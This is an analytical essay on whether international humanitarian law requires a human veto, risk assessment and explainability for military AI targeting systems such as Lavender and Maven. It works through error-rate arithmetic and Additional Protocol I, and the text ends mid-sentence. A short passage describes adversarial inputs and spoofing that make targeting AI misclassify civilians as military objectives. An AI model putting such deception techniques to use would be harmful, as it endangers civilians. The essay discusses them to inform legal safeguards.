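# Human veto, risk assessment and explainability as legal duties for military AI with known error rates

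## Military AI, the law of war and the three proposed duties

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find, rank and sometimes attack targets. An army that tests a system before using it learns roughly what kinds of mistakes it makes and how often. States wrote international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, with human attackers in mind. Lawyers now disagree about what it requires of an attacker who knows that a machine will sometimes mistake a civilian for a fighter. Proposals repeatedly call for the same three measures: a person who can stop an attack, a risk assessment before the system goes into use, and output that people can understand.

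Suppose an army has bought software that searches drone video for enemy fighters. Before an operation in a town, the testing team tells the commander that the software is usually right but sometimes marks civilians, most often men carrying long tools at dusk. She can leave it unused, use it only outside the town, have an officer check every person it marks, or accept the errors as a hazard of war. Leaving it unused is not obviously safer, because soldiers misidentify people too. But she knows before anyone fires what kind of mistake to expect. Does that knowledge create a preventive duty, an obligation to take measures against a foreseeable harm before it happens, and if so, which measures does it require?

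Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, recounts +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominated tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to that reporting, intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, often only to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that some of the identifications were wrong.

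### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting IHL, describes how such weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines fit the definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. A missile that only steers itself to a target chosen by a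 person does not fit the definition.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who decide whether to attack. Lavender is one, and the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is another. Human Rights Watch notes that US forces reportedly used Maven in the 2026 campaign against Iran to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

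An autonomous weapon's error can lead directly to death. If a bus's heat and outline resemble those of a troop carrier, the bus matches the target profile and the weapon fires. An earlier version of the position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), links this danger to the weapon's reliability in its particular surroundings. It adds that such weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies hack, spoof and deceive them.

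With decision support, the same mistake first reaches a person as a recommendation, and it kills only if that person approves it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes approval more likely. Approval is also more likely when the screen gives no sign that the inference behind a recommendation is weak, a problem Human Rights Watch raises.

In practice, the difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support tools can be small. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and that militaries typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars or warships, mostly in places without civilians. A decision-support tool whose users have 20 seconds to consider each name in a crowded city may well leave less room for human judgment than an automatic gun on a ship.

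### The law that already applies

Three principles of IHL govern every attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting and regain it afterwards, so a person's status can change between a system's classification and the strike.

Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

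The principle of precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit the harm. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations at the time.

If the commander in the town believes her software when it mistakes a farmer for a fighter, she is not aiming at a civilian as such, so it is hard to show that she broke the rule of distinction. An ordinary proportionality assessment also tends to miss the mistake, because it counts the farmer as the target, not as a bystander. Where errors are known, the duty to take precautions is therefore the main legal constraint. The other main constraint is the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which are those that an attacker cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC argues that an autonomous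 weapon may fall under this ban if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does.

The most detailed statement of these rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and deals mainly with wars between states. Most states have joined it, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran have not. Customary international law still binds them. It develops from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The core of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions is part of that law, though governments outside the Protocol dispute parts of its wording.

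The reach of the Protocol's Article 36 is less settled. Article 36 requires a state to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that this obligation "arguably reflects" customary law and so binds states outside the treaty. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, says only that such states often conduct similar reviews. That claim is safer, because a habit of reviewing weapons does not show that a government thinks the law requires it.

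### What each duty would require

A human veto is a person's power to refuse a proposed attack or stop one already under way. A duty to provide a veto would mean that, for every attack a system proposes or begins, someone has that power and can use it in time. Using the veto mostly means rejecting a recommendation in the case of decision support, and aborting an attack in the case of an autonomous weapon.

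Human involvement is a much looser idea than a veto. The engineer who trained the model and the officer who marked out the weapon's search area are both involved, yet both may be unable to halt a given strike. "Meaningful human control", a phrase used by Human Rights Watch and many campaigners, covers the veto and much else, such as limits on the speed and scale of operations. A veto can also be a formality. One officer who worked with Lavender was formally free to refuse, but reportedly described adding no value except as a rubber stamp. Khachatryan presumably has such cases in mind when he calls for a "genuine human veto at every stage".

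In this debate, a risk assessment is a structured, documented examination done before a system is deployed. Assessors start with the system's error profile, which is what is known about the kinds of errors it makes, how often it makes them and under what conditions. They then estimate the harm those errors could cause in the intended use, look for ways to reduce it, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

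This overlaps with legal review, and it is easy to suppose that an army which does the one has done the other. But the reviewing lawyer asks whether the use of the weapon would break the law, in some circumstances or in all. An ordinary rifle passes easily. The risk assessor asks whom this system is likely to hit by mistake in this town, with these operators, and what would bring the number down. Assaad and Dorsey supply a telling example: in their view Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and the trouble lies more in how the military used them. They also describe how Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, began as a tool for analysing video until operators, by experimenting, turned it to targeting. Approval of the first use tells a commander little about the second. (Assaad and Dorsey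 conclude that such a shift calls for a fresh legal review, so a good review process would narrow the gap.)

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. A duty of explainability would let the officer who receives a target nomination find out the reasons for it. For example, the software might have marked a man because his phone spent three nights in a house that fighters use. The officer could then check who else lives there and might find that the man's mother does, which could explain his stays.

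Traceability is the ability to reconstruct the data, settings and decisions behind an output afterwards. It helps investigators and engineers, but it comes too late for the man with the phone. It also doesn't guarantee an explanation, because even with a complete log of everything that went into a neural network, its makers may be unable to say why it picked him. Reliability is how consistently a system performs correctly under given conditions. A system can be very reliable but completely opaque, or produce a clear explanation for a wrong answer. Human Rights Watch lists reliability, explainability, traceability and predictability as separate demands.

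### The same duties in civilian law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a civilian statute, already contains versions of all three duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, and certain AI safety components in regulated products.

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also test the product before release against predefined metrics and probability thresholds. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

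Article 13, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to tell the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) how accurate the system was in testing and what foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy. The provider must also describe the system's capacity to give information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This is much weaker than a rule that every output must come with reasons. The article lists accuracy, explanation and logs as separate items.

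Article 14, in the European Commission's text, covers human oversight. The people assigned to it must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Only the powers to override the output and halt the system amount to a veto. For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt police and border work from this requirement as disproportionate.

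The articles also depend on one another. Oversight under Article 14 is aimed in particular at the risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied, and the instructions under Article 13 must describe the oversight measures. Article 9 lists providing that information among the ways to manage risk. The drafters evidently did not expect a stop button to help much unless its user knew when to press it.

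Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The reason given in the preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells one product to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act, but an army that uses a civilian product for targeting need not.

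Even civilian providers do not have to obey the three articles yet. The original Act would have applied them to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays in the technical standards that providers need to comply. Most of those standards are still missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The Act shows that a legislature can write these duties into one law, but it does not yet provide evidence that they work.

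### Who wants new rules for weapons

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, the UN Secretary-General and many states want binding rules that would include some or all of these duties. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to launch negotiations at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the UN had joined the renewed call. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits that include effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. Its paper does not cover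 decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch does, and wants a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have secured meaningful human control and explainable, traceable systems. The United States and Russia, among others, have maintained that existing law suffices. The parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but states "hold different views", as the ICRC told the Secretary-General in 2024, about which limits and requirements follow from the existing rules. A government that considers those rules sufficient still has to say what they require of the commander in the town.

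## What a known error rate says and what it leaves out

Even if the testers correctly tell the commander in the town that her software has an error rate of 1%, more than half of the people it marks could be civilians. She might wrongly conclude from the figure that one in every hundred is a civilian.

### One system, several error rates

A false positive is a protected person or object that a system marks as a target. A false negative is a real target that it fails to mark. People measure false positives in two ways, which divide the same mistakes by different totals. The false positive rate is the fraction of protected people and objects examined that the system wrongly marks as targets. The share of wrong nominations is the fraction of the system's proposed targets that are not lawful targets.

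The gap between these rates depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines. Suppose a system examines 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are lawful targets, a base rate of 1%. It finds 90% of the targets, so it nominates 900 and misses 100. It also wrongly marks 1% of the 99,000 protected people, which adds 990 names. The list then has 1,890 names, and 52% of them are wrong.

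If the same system operates in a place where 10,000 of the 100,000 people are lawful targets, it nominates 9,000 of them and 900 of the 90,000 protected people, so only about 9% of its nominations are wrong. This share is lower because lawful targets make up more of the population, not because the software has improved.

In symbols, let b be the base rate, d the share of real targets that the system finds, and f the false positive rate. Then:

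share of wrong nominations = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d × b]

When real targets are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to one, so even a small f can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

A tester could truthfully report the more flattering figure of 98.9%, the share of all 100,000 people in the first population whom the system classifies correctly. However, a system that never marked anyone would classify 99% correctly.

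Even a detailed legal study, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), switches between these measures. It introduces the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are classified as targets, which suggests dividing by the number of non-targets. Later it imagines a group of marked people of whom 99% are real targets and puts the rate at 1 in 100, which is the share of nominations that are wrong. In the worked example, the first reading would give 1% and the second 52%.

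The base rate is also the number the commander is least likely to know. She wants the software because she doesn't know who the fighters are, and she may not know how many there are either. The base rate changes when civilians flee or fighters leave, and the share of wrong nominations changes with it.

### Choosing the threshold

Many of these systems give each person a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score above which a person counts as a target. Suppose the army in the example raises the threshold, so that the system finds only 60% of the real targets but wrongly marks only 0.1% of the protected people. With 1,000 real targets in the population, it nominates 600 of them and 99 protected people. The share of nominations that are wrong falls from 52% to 14%, and the number of real targets missed rises from 100 to 400.

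| Population of 100,000 | Real targets nominated | Real targets missed | Protected people nominated | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, lower threshold | 900 | 100 | 990 | 52% |
| 1,000 targets, higher threshold | 600 | 400 | 99 | 14% |
| 10,000 targets, lower threshold | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 10,000 targets, higher threshold | 6,000 | 4,000 | 90 | 1.5% |

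With 1,000 targets, going back to the lower threshold adds 300 fighters and 891 protected people to the list, or about three protected people for each extra fighter. With 10,000 targets, the same change adds 3,000 fighters and 810 protected people, or about one protected person for every four extra fighters. An army that keeps the same threshold from one town to the next may therefore accept a very different ratio of protected people to fighters without noticing.

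The software cannot determine which trade-off is right. The 891 people could be killed because their data resemble a fighter's. The 300 fighters may kill soldiers or civilians if the army leaves them alone. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much of the danger each group will bear, even if the choice reaches the commander as a technical setting. The two mistakes are not quite equivalent, because an army can look again for a fighter it missed but cannot undo a strike on a civilian.

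Better data or a better model can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. Wolf discusses a more complex calculation that halves the false positives but takes longer. Any given system still has the trade-off, though, and Wolf expects the commander to quantify both sides. The rules on precautions then govern her choice. The threshold also determines how many wrong names a human reviewer has to catch.

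### The 10% attributed to Lavender

The best-known published accuracy figure for a targeting system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, which held some 37,000 names at their peak.

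The staff sampled people the system had already selected, so the other 10% is the share of its nominations that were wrong. The false positive rate, which is the share of protected people wrongly marked, would be far lower. If 3,700 of the 37,000 nominations were wrong and Lavender had scored roughly two million protected people, it had wrongly marked fewer than 0.2% of them. A press officer could have quoted either figure for the same mistakes. The staff could not tell from this sample how many militants Lavender missed, because nobody had checked the people it left off the list.

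Multiplying 37,000 by 10% gives only an illustrative figure, because the threshold reportedly changed. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described constant pressure for more targets. He said that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and the system then began to include police officers and civil defence workers. If so, the 10% applies to Lavender at only one threshold. The share of wrong nominations would normally be higher at a lower threshold, and measuring the increase would require a new sample.

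The figure also covers only one step before a strike. Wolf separates classifying a person as a target from later identifying and locating that person, and each step has its own errors. According to the officers, another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a marked person came home. Sometimes the target was not in the house when the bomb hit. A strike on someone among the correctly classified 90% could therefore still kill only other people.

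A later +972 Magazine investigation, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, cannot confirm or refute the 10% error rate in choosing targets. It draws on a classified record of militants the army believed it had killed, and its 83% is the civilian share of all the dead. That share includes families who died beside a correctly identified fighter and people who died in attacks that had nothing to do with Lavender.

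The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the whole account. On a page first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them for unlawful strikes. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and says that being listed there can never be the sole basis for an attack. It also says that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. Neither statement gives an error rate, although the IDF says on the 2024 page that the tools make mistakes less likely. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald carried, the IDF likewise said the tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led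 process" but gave no number.

The denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a public presentation from February 2023, cited by Human Rights Watch (2024), in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation supports the officers' account of what kind of system it was, but not the 10% error rate, which still depends on anonymous testimony about an unpublished sample.

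Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the accounts by suggesting that the IDF describes how the tools and procedures are meant to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment beneath the essay that testimony from unnamed sources deserves much more caution. Elliott's reading is plausible as an account of the haste, but Cox's objection is stronger against a precise percentage. It is safest to treat the 10% as a report of what officers believed about their system. That belief matters for a duty that depends on what an attacker knew, even if the true figure was different.

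### What counts as a correct answer

To measure a system's error rate, testers need ground truth, a record of the right answers. This is easy enough to get for a tank, because someone can go and look, but whether a person belongs to an armed group may itself be in dispute. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine asked whether a man who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether a former member is one.

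This matters for the Lavender sample because the investigation describes the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere takes the 10% to be people outside its military wing. Hamas also ran a government, with police and civil servants. If the checkers counted a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry as a correct answer, more than 10% of nominations were not lawful targets. The training data reportedly had a similar problem. A source who worked with the data science team said that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers among the examples.

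The low base rate of militants is another reason to ask what the checkers counted as correct. The IDF says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, which is perhaps 1% or 2% of a population of 2.3 million. A system has to be extremely selective to find so small a group with only 10% of its nominations wrong. Lavender may have been that selective, but a generous definition of success would produce the same figure.

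Human Rights Watch identifies a related weakness in how the system probably learned. In "positive unlabeled learning", the method that the officer from Unit 8200 presented, engineers supply examples of suspected militants and data on many other people who have no confirmed label. The software looks for unlabelled people who resemble the examples. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some may be undiscovered militants, so when the software picks one out, the data cannot show whether it is right. A tester would have to investigate people one by one, and even then would be comparing the software's choices with an analyst's judgement.

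### Proxies that stop working

Wolf usefully distinguishes what makes someone a lawful target from what makes the person look like one. A person carrying munitions for an armed group may be a target because of that act, which a system could in principle detect. More often, the system relies on proxies, features that only tend to occur together with being a target. A uniform is usually a good proxy. According to +972 Magazine, a book by the commander of Unit 8200 suggests weaker ones, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

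Designers combine weak proxies to get a stronger signal. In one of Wolf's invented examples, someone who shows all ten features in a set has a 90% probability of being a target, and someone who shows nine has an 80% or 75% probability, depending on which feature is missing. Each probability describes the population in which it was measured, and it holds only while people in that population keep behaving the same way.

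People under bombardment move house, lose phones and borrow new ones, so habits that once distinguished militants become common among everybody else. B. said that a typical Lavender error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home. Human Rights Watch concludes that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for a person in a conflict zone. An error rate measured from peacetime records would fail to reflect most of these changes, and even one measured in the second week of a war could be out of date by the sixth.

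### Errors fall unevenly

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In the worked example, the system wrongly marks 990 of 99,000 protected people. Suppose that 5,000 of these people are police officers, rescue workers and relatives of fighters, whose calls and contacts look suspicious, and that the system marks 500 of them. It would then mark 490 of the other 94,000. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but it is 10% for the 5,000 and about 0.5% for everyone else, so people in the first group are nearly twenty times as likely to be wrongly marked. The officers said that Lavender did wrongly flag police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, along with people who happened to share a militant's name and nickname.

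Training data can also produce this effect. Wolf imagines software trained on data in which most fighters belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may treat signs of the fighters' ethnicity as signs that someone is a target. If the army then uses it in a region where the civilians also belong to the fighters' ethnic group, those civilians will bear most of the errors. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that a system could treat all civilian men as combatants. Both writers describe a mechanism but give no measurements, so they cannot show how large the effect is in any system now in use. An army can measure it by breaking down its test results by group.

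### Maven's figures, and what snow did to them

The published figures for the American Maven system are easier to interpret than Lavender's because they mostly concern objects in images. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that early in the programme, a week after combat trials began, an algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024 and the Kyiv Independent repeats, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

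The comparison favours the soldiers, but it is narrow. It appears to measure only how many tanks each recognised. If so, it leaves out how often either mistook a bus for a tank, which is the error that kills civilians. A system could recognise only 30% of tanks and never mistake a bus for one, or recognise nearly all tanks and mistake every bus for one. The comparison also doesn't measure whether Maven can tell a fighter from a civilian.

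The figures are more useful as evidence that a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to performance in another. *The world this wiki*, a personal digest site that points readers to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, describes models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dust. In both the snow and the jungle, the change of scenery was enough to cut the success rate by half or more, without an enemy trying to fool the models. These numbers reach the public second-hand and without the test conditions, so their precise values deserve little weight, but the size of the drops is hard to ignore.

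The same digest reports that Maven still produced about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. This is another kind of error rate, measured per unit of area. At that rate, an officer searching 50 square kilometres could expect about 500 false detections. She could not work out what share of all detections was wrong without also knowing how many were correct.

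The available figures for the 2026 campaign against Iran, the largest known use of Maven, measure volume. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 targets struck within 24 hours with the system's help, and 13,000 within a month. If 1% of those 13,000 targets were wrong and nobody caught the errors, there would be 130 wrongful strikes. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, ask how well the AI performed, among other questions, and note that key details of the war "remain largely hidden".

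Shabibi's journalistic investigation of strike outcomes, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It uses data on American strikes in Somalia from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Strikes and civilian deaths there rose after Maven arrived. But Bureau of AI's summary of the findings, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, notes that changes in American policy also contributed. More permissive rules could have raised the toll with no change in accuracy. The findings undercut confident claims that Maven made strikes safer, but they do not establish the system's error rate.

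None of this shows that people working alone would do better. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. Human error caused the vast majority, with soldiers either missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking civilians for combatants. Because the analysis covers only known failures, it does not give the share of all human decisions that go wrong and cannot be compared with a machine's error rate. An army comparing a system with its present practice therefore has to measure the error rate of that practice too.

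### Deception and errors nobody finds

Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to the software. Fighters who suspect that an army tracks their phones can give them to other people, and those who learn that a system looks for uniforms can stop wearing them. Wolf observes that members of armed groups may deliberately avoid showing any reliable sign of membership. These tactics let more real targets escape, and giving away a phone can also shift suspicion to whoever now carries it.

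Viveros Álvarez describes a more technical attack, in which someone feeds the system inputs designed to make it classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. She also warns that if fighters misuse a single school bus or ambulance, a system could begin to treat all such vehicles as legitimate objectives. Like her warning about civilian men, these are possibilities she does not support with measurements. They still make testing difficult, because a random sample of ordinary cases gives a good estimate of ordinary errors, but an adversary looks for the rare case that the sample left out and will repeat it once it works.

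A known error rate also leaves out mistakes that are never recorded. In 2019, during the American raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends, according to the Bureau of AI's summary. A ground commander called in an attack. The friends died and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

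An army that learns its error rate from such reviews would record no error here. Rates from the field tend to be too low because they include only the mistakes that somebody reported, the army investigated and its reviewers accepted. It is also unclear whether the software made an error. If its task was to find vehicles, it found one, and the fatal inference that the people inside were a threat came later. A test of the detector could count its output on the image that preceded the strike as correct.

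### Measured here, measured elsewhere, never measured

"The army knew the error rate" can describe very different situations. The claim is strongest when the army has measured the rate in the conditions of use, with the same threshold, a similar population and season, and a definition of a correct answer that matches the law. If the officers' account is right, the Lavender sample came fairly close to this for a short time, because staff drew it during the war from the system's actual nominations. Its weaknesses were the definition of a Hamas operative and everything that changed afterwards. How many cases such a sample needs is a question for risk assessment.

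More often the army will have a rate measured somewhere else, such as on the manufacturer's test range or in last year's campaign, which is still useful knowledge. A commander who has seen Maven's results in snow cannot predict the error rate in her own winter, but she has good reason to expect it to be higher than the measured rate. She may also know what kinds of errors the system makes better than how often it makes them. A warning that the software confuses long tools with rifles at dusk is more likely to hold in another town than any percentage is. Even a rate measured where the army is fighting becomes a rate from different conditions if the army lowers the system's threshold on a day with few targets.

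An army may also have no error rate because it never measured one, though it could have. This differs from not knowing how a system performs in a situation that nobody could have tested. Wolf lists establishing the rate of false positives as the first possible precaution when a system relies on proxies, because without that rate nobody can judge what further precautions would achieve. Staff reportedly finished the Lavender check within about two weeks of the war's start, which suggests that measurement need not take long. Whether the law treats an army that failed to measure the rate as if it had known the rate depends on what the law requires an attacker to find out.

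Checks on individual targets also provide information about the system, which an army loses when it stops checking. B. recalled that officers checked more thoroughly at first but later confirmed only the target's sex. Each fuller check gave them a chance to find and count a wrong nomination, so an army that drops such checks will record fewer errors, whether or not it makes fewer.

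## When the law of war requires an attacker to prevent a foreseen error

The case for the three duties rests on four premises:

1. A known error rate makes some wrongful strikes foreseeable.
2. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to reduce foreseeable wrongful strikes.
3. A human veto, a risk assessment and understandable output reduce them.
4. These measures are feasible.

In this argument, a wrongful strike is one that hits a protected person or object because the attacker mistook it for a target. Whether such a strike is also unlawful is a separate and often disputed question. If all four premises are true, existing law already requires the three measures, and a new treaty would only state them explicitly.

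The first two premises are the same for a veto, an assessment and an explanation. The last two depend on facts that differ between these measures, so each measure has to satisfy them separately. A second look at a drone image may take a minute, for example, whereas nobody may be able to explain a neural network's output, however long they have.

### Foreseeing errors without knowing which

Suppose 1% of a system's nominations are wrong and an army strikes 300 of them without further checks. It should expect about three wrongful strikes. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. At the 10% error rate that officers attributed to Lavender, the probability exceeds 99% after 50 strikes.

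But a commander attacks one man at a time, and she can't tell from the error rate whether the system is wrong about him. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) finds that courts, investigators and most scholars also examine single incidents, and that the law has no mechanism for dealing with systemic errors.

This objection is weaker than it seems. If the commander knows nothing else about the man, the share of wrong nominations is her best estimate of the chance that he is a civilian. In the example where only one person in a hundred was a fighter, that chance was 52%. A commander who knows this and strikes on the nomination alone is attacking someone who is more likely than not a civilian. She can learn more from an error profile. If it shows that the software misclassifies long tools as rifles at dusk, she has a specific reason to distrust the nomination of a man carrying something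 long at that hour.

An attacker can prevent errors without learning which ones she prevented. Like a speed limit, raising the threshold or switching the software off at dusk spares people whom nobody will identify.

Legal reasoning about air strikes has used rates in the attacker's favor. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reasoned that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate. That is sensible, but an army that cites a low error rate in its defense can hardly dismiss a high one as irrelevant.

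A duty triggered by foreseeable error would apply to all of warfare, because every weapon can fail and every soldier makes mistakes. This is the other objection to such a duty, but the evidence suggests that the duty should apply that broadly. Through a lawsuit, Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Hathaway and Khan conclude that known failures in the system made civilian deaths "not only likely, but inevitable", a result that does not require AI. The rules on precautions were always meant for fallible people, and they require what is feasible rather than perfection.

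The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defends autonomous weapons by arguing that people have biases and negative emotions that machines lack, so machines may comply better with the law. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, disputes both the comparison and the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability. Who is right matters less to a preventive duty than either side might think. For example, officers working alone might be wrong in 5% of their target nominations and the software in 3%, while a one-minute check would bring the software down to 1%. The army would have good reason to prefer the software and to add the check, and the software's advantage over the officers wouldn't excuse the army from adding it.

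So the first premise holds, provided the army has an error rate that fits the conditions it is fighting in, or at least knows what kinds of error to expect there.

### What Additional Protocol I requires

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Military operations include more than attacks, so the rule plausibly applies to staff who set a threshold weeks before an attack. But it doesn't specify any measures, which makes a breach hard to prove.

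Article 57(2)(a)(i) is more exact. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. Wolf considers this rule likely to be customary law too, in wars between states and in wars against armed groups, which matters for the United States and Israel. (A related duty, to cancel an attack once the mistake becomes apparent, applies after the decision.)

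The verification rule is the main support for the second premise, but it is narrower than the premise. It requires an attacker to check targets, not to reduce every foreseeable harm by every means. The difference is small when the harm comes from mistaking civilians for fighters, because better verification prevents that mistake. The rule also applies to planners and commanders, and doesn't obviously cover engineers or procurement officials, whose obligations need another source.

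Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. A known error rate seems to put every nomination in doubt, since any of them could be wrong. Whether this triggers the presumptions depends on how much doubt the law tolerates.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those by means that nobody can aim reliably. Wolf argues that this ban may cover a targeting method with an extremely high rate of false positives that its human operators fail to correct. The ban does not mention feasibility, so an army cannot plead that a more discriminating method would have cost too much. It also sets no numerical limit, though courts have come closest to supplying one in cases about inaccurate rockets and shells.

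### What makes a precaution feasible

The second premise depends mostly on what "feasible" means. Negotiators discussed the term at length when they drafted the Protocol, but the usual definition leaves open how an attacker should combine humanitarian and military considerations.

Wolf reads feasibility as a comparison between a precaution's humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it would spare, and its military disadvantages (slower operations, more staff, greater danger to the army's own troops, and targets that escape). A precaution is feasible, and therefore obligatory, if the benefit outweighs the disadvantages. The rule is unusual because it lets a state argue that a particular check on its targets would hamper its operations too much, an argument no state may use to justify deliberately bombing civilian buildings.

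In his example, a slower calculation halves the number of wrong nominations, but how many people that spares depends on the error rate. It spares 100 of every 1,000 people nominated if two nominations in ten are wrong, and five if one in 100 is wrong. The delay is the same in both cases, so the law might require the slower calculation in the first but not the second, and an army needs to know its error rate to know its obligations.

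Wolf's other contribution is to ask where in the process the duty applies. He divides the use of a decision-support system into stages:

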